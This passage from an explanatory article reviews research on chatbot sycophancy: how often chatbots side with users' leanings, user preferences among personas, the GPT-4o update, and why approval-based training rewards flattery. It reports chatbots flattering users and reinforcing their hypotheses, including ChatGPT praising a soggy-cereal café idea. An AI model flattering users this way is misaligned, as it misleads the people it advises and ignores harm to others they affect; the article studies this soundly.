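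The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 per cent expected the two groups to move further apart. The chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. Making it more sycophantic weakened the moderating effect, but did not push people further apart than they would have been without a chatbot.

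A likely reason is that the chatbot supplied information that people lacked, including arguments against their first idea. When it has only the user's account, as in a private quarrel, it has less to add. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) mathematically models the extreme case, in which a chatbot offers only examples that fit the user's current hypothesis. In this model, even a perfectly rational user becomes very confident on little evidence. In the paper's experiment, 105 people who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident in their own hypotheses.

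### How much agreement users want

If users always preferred a more agreeable chatbot, training on approval would keep making chatbots more sycophantic. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), which tested several chatbot personas, users rated the "objective" persona 3.66 for respect on a five-point scale and the most sycophantic persona 4.47. Ratings of the ordinary version did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic ones. The table compares these results with those of the other studies.

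| Study | Versions compared | Version that users favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Agreeing, disapproving | Agreeing |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging | Sycophantic, chosen by 54.6% of 500 people |
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Sycophantic, ordinary, objective | Sycophantic or ordinary |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary, more sycophantic | Ordinary |

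These results fit together if approval rises with agreeableness up to roughly the level of ordinary chatbots and then levels off or falls. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to what users like best. They also compared 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. If so, commercial pressure might keep chatbots about as sycophantic as they are now without making them steadily more so. However, the topics differed, and people may want more sympathy when discussing a break-up than when estimating a tax bill.

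The GPT-4o update doesn't fit this explanation well, because users in the A/B test preferred a version that many others found absurd after launch. Perhaps people enjoy a compliment in one answer but tire of compliments in every answer. That would be consistent with OpenAI's admission that it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The users who complained in public may also have been unlike the average user.

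Approval and engagement can also differ. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, users rated the objective persona and the most sycophantic one quite differently, but exchanged an average of 3.57 rounds of messages per discussion with the objective persona and 3.28 with the sycophantic one. A company that counted messages would have seen little difference between them.

### How chatbots differ from feeds

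Training on approval can push a chatbot further towards flattery than a ranker could go, because the chatbot can write praise for each user's own plans instead of relying on posts that already exist. After the April update, when a user jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

The same power makes some mistakes easier to reverse. When Facebook changed its ranking, publishers and political parties had months to change how they wrote, and a new formula would not have changed their habits immediately. OpenAI's model writes the text, and OpenAI could replace that model in about a day. But restoring an earlier model doesn't undo what people have already come to believe or done on the replaced model's advice.

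A thumbs-up from the person who received the advice is a more deliberate judgement than a click, but it may still be a poor guide to that person's welfare. Users press the button before they have acted on the advice, and they may not recognise flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the agreeing chatbot as objective about as often as the disapproving one. Even if every user could judge the advice perfectly, a reward based on their ratings would leave out the harm to the other person in a quarrel, who doesn't rate the answer.
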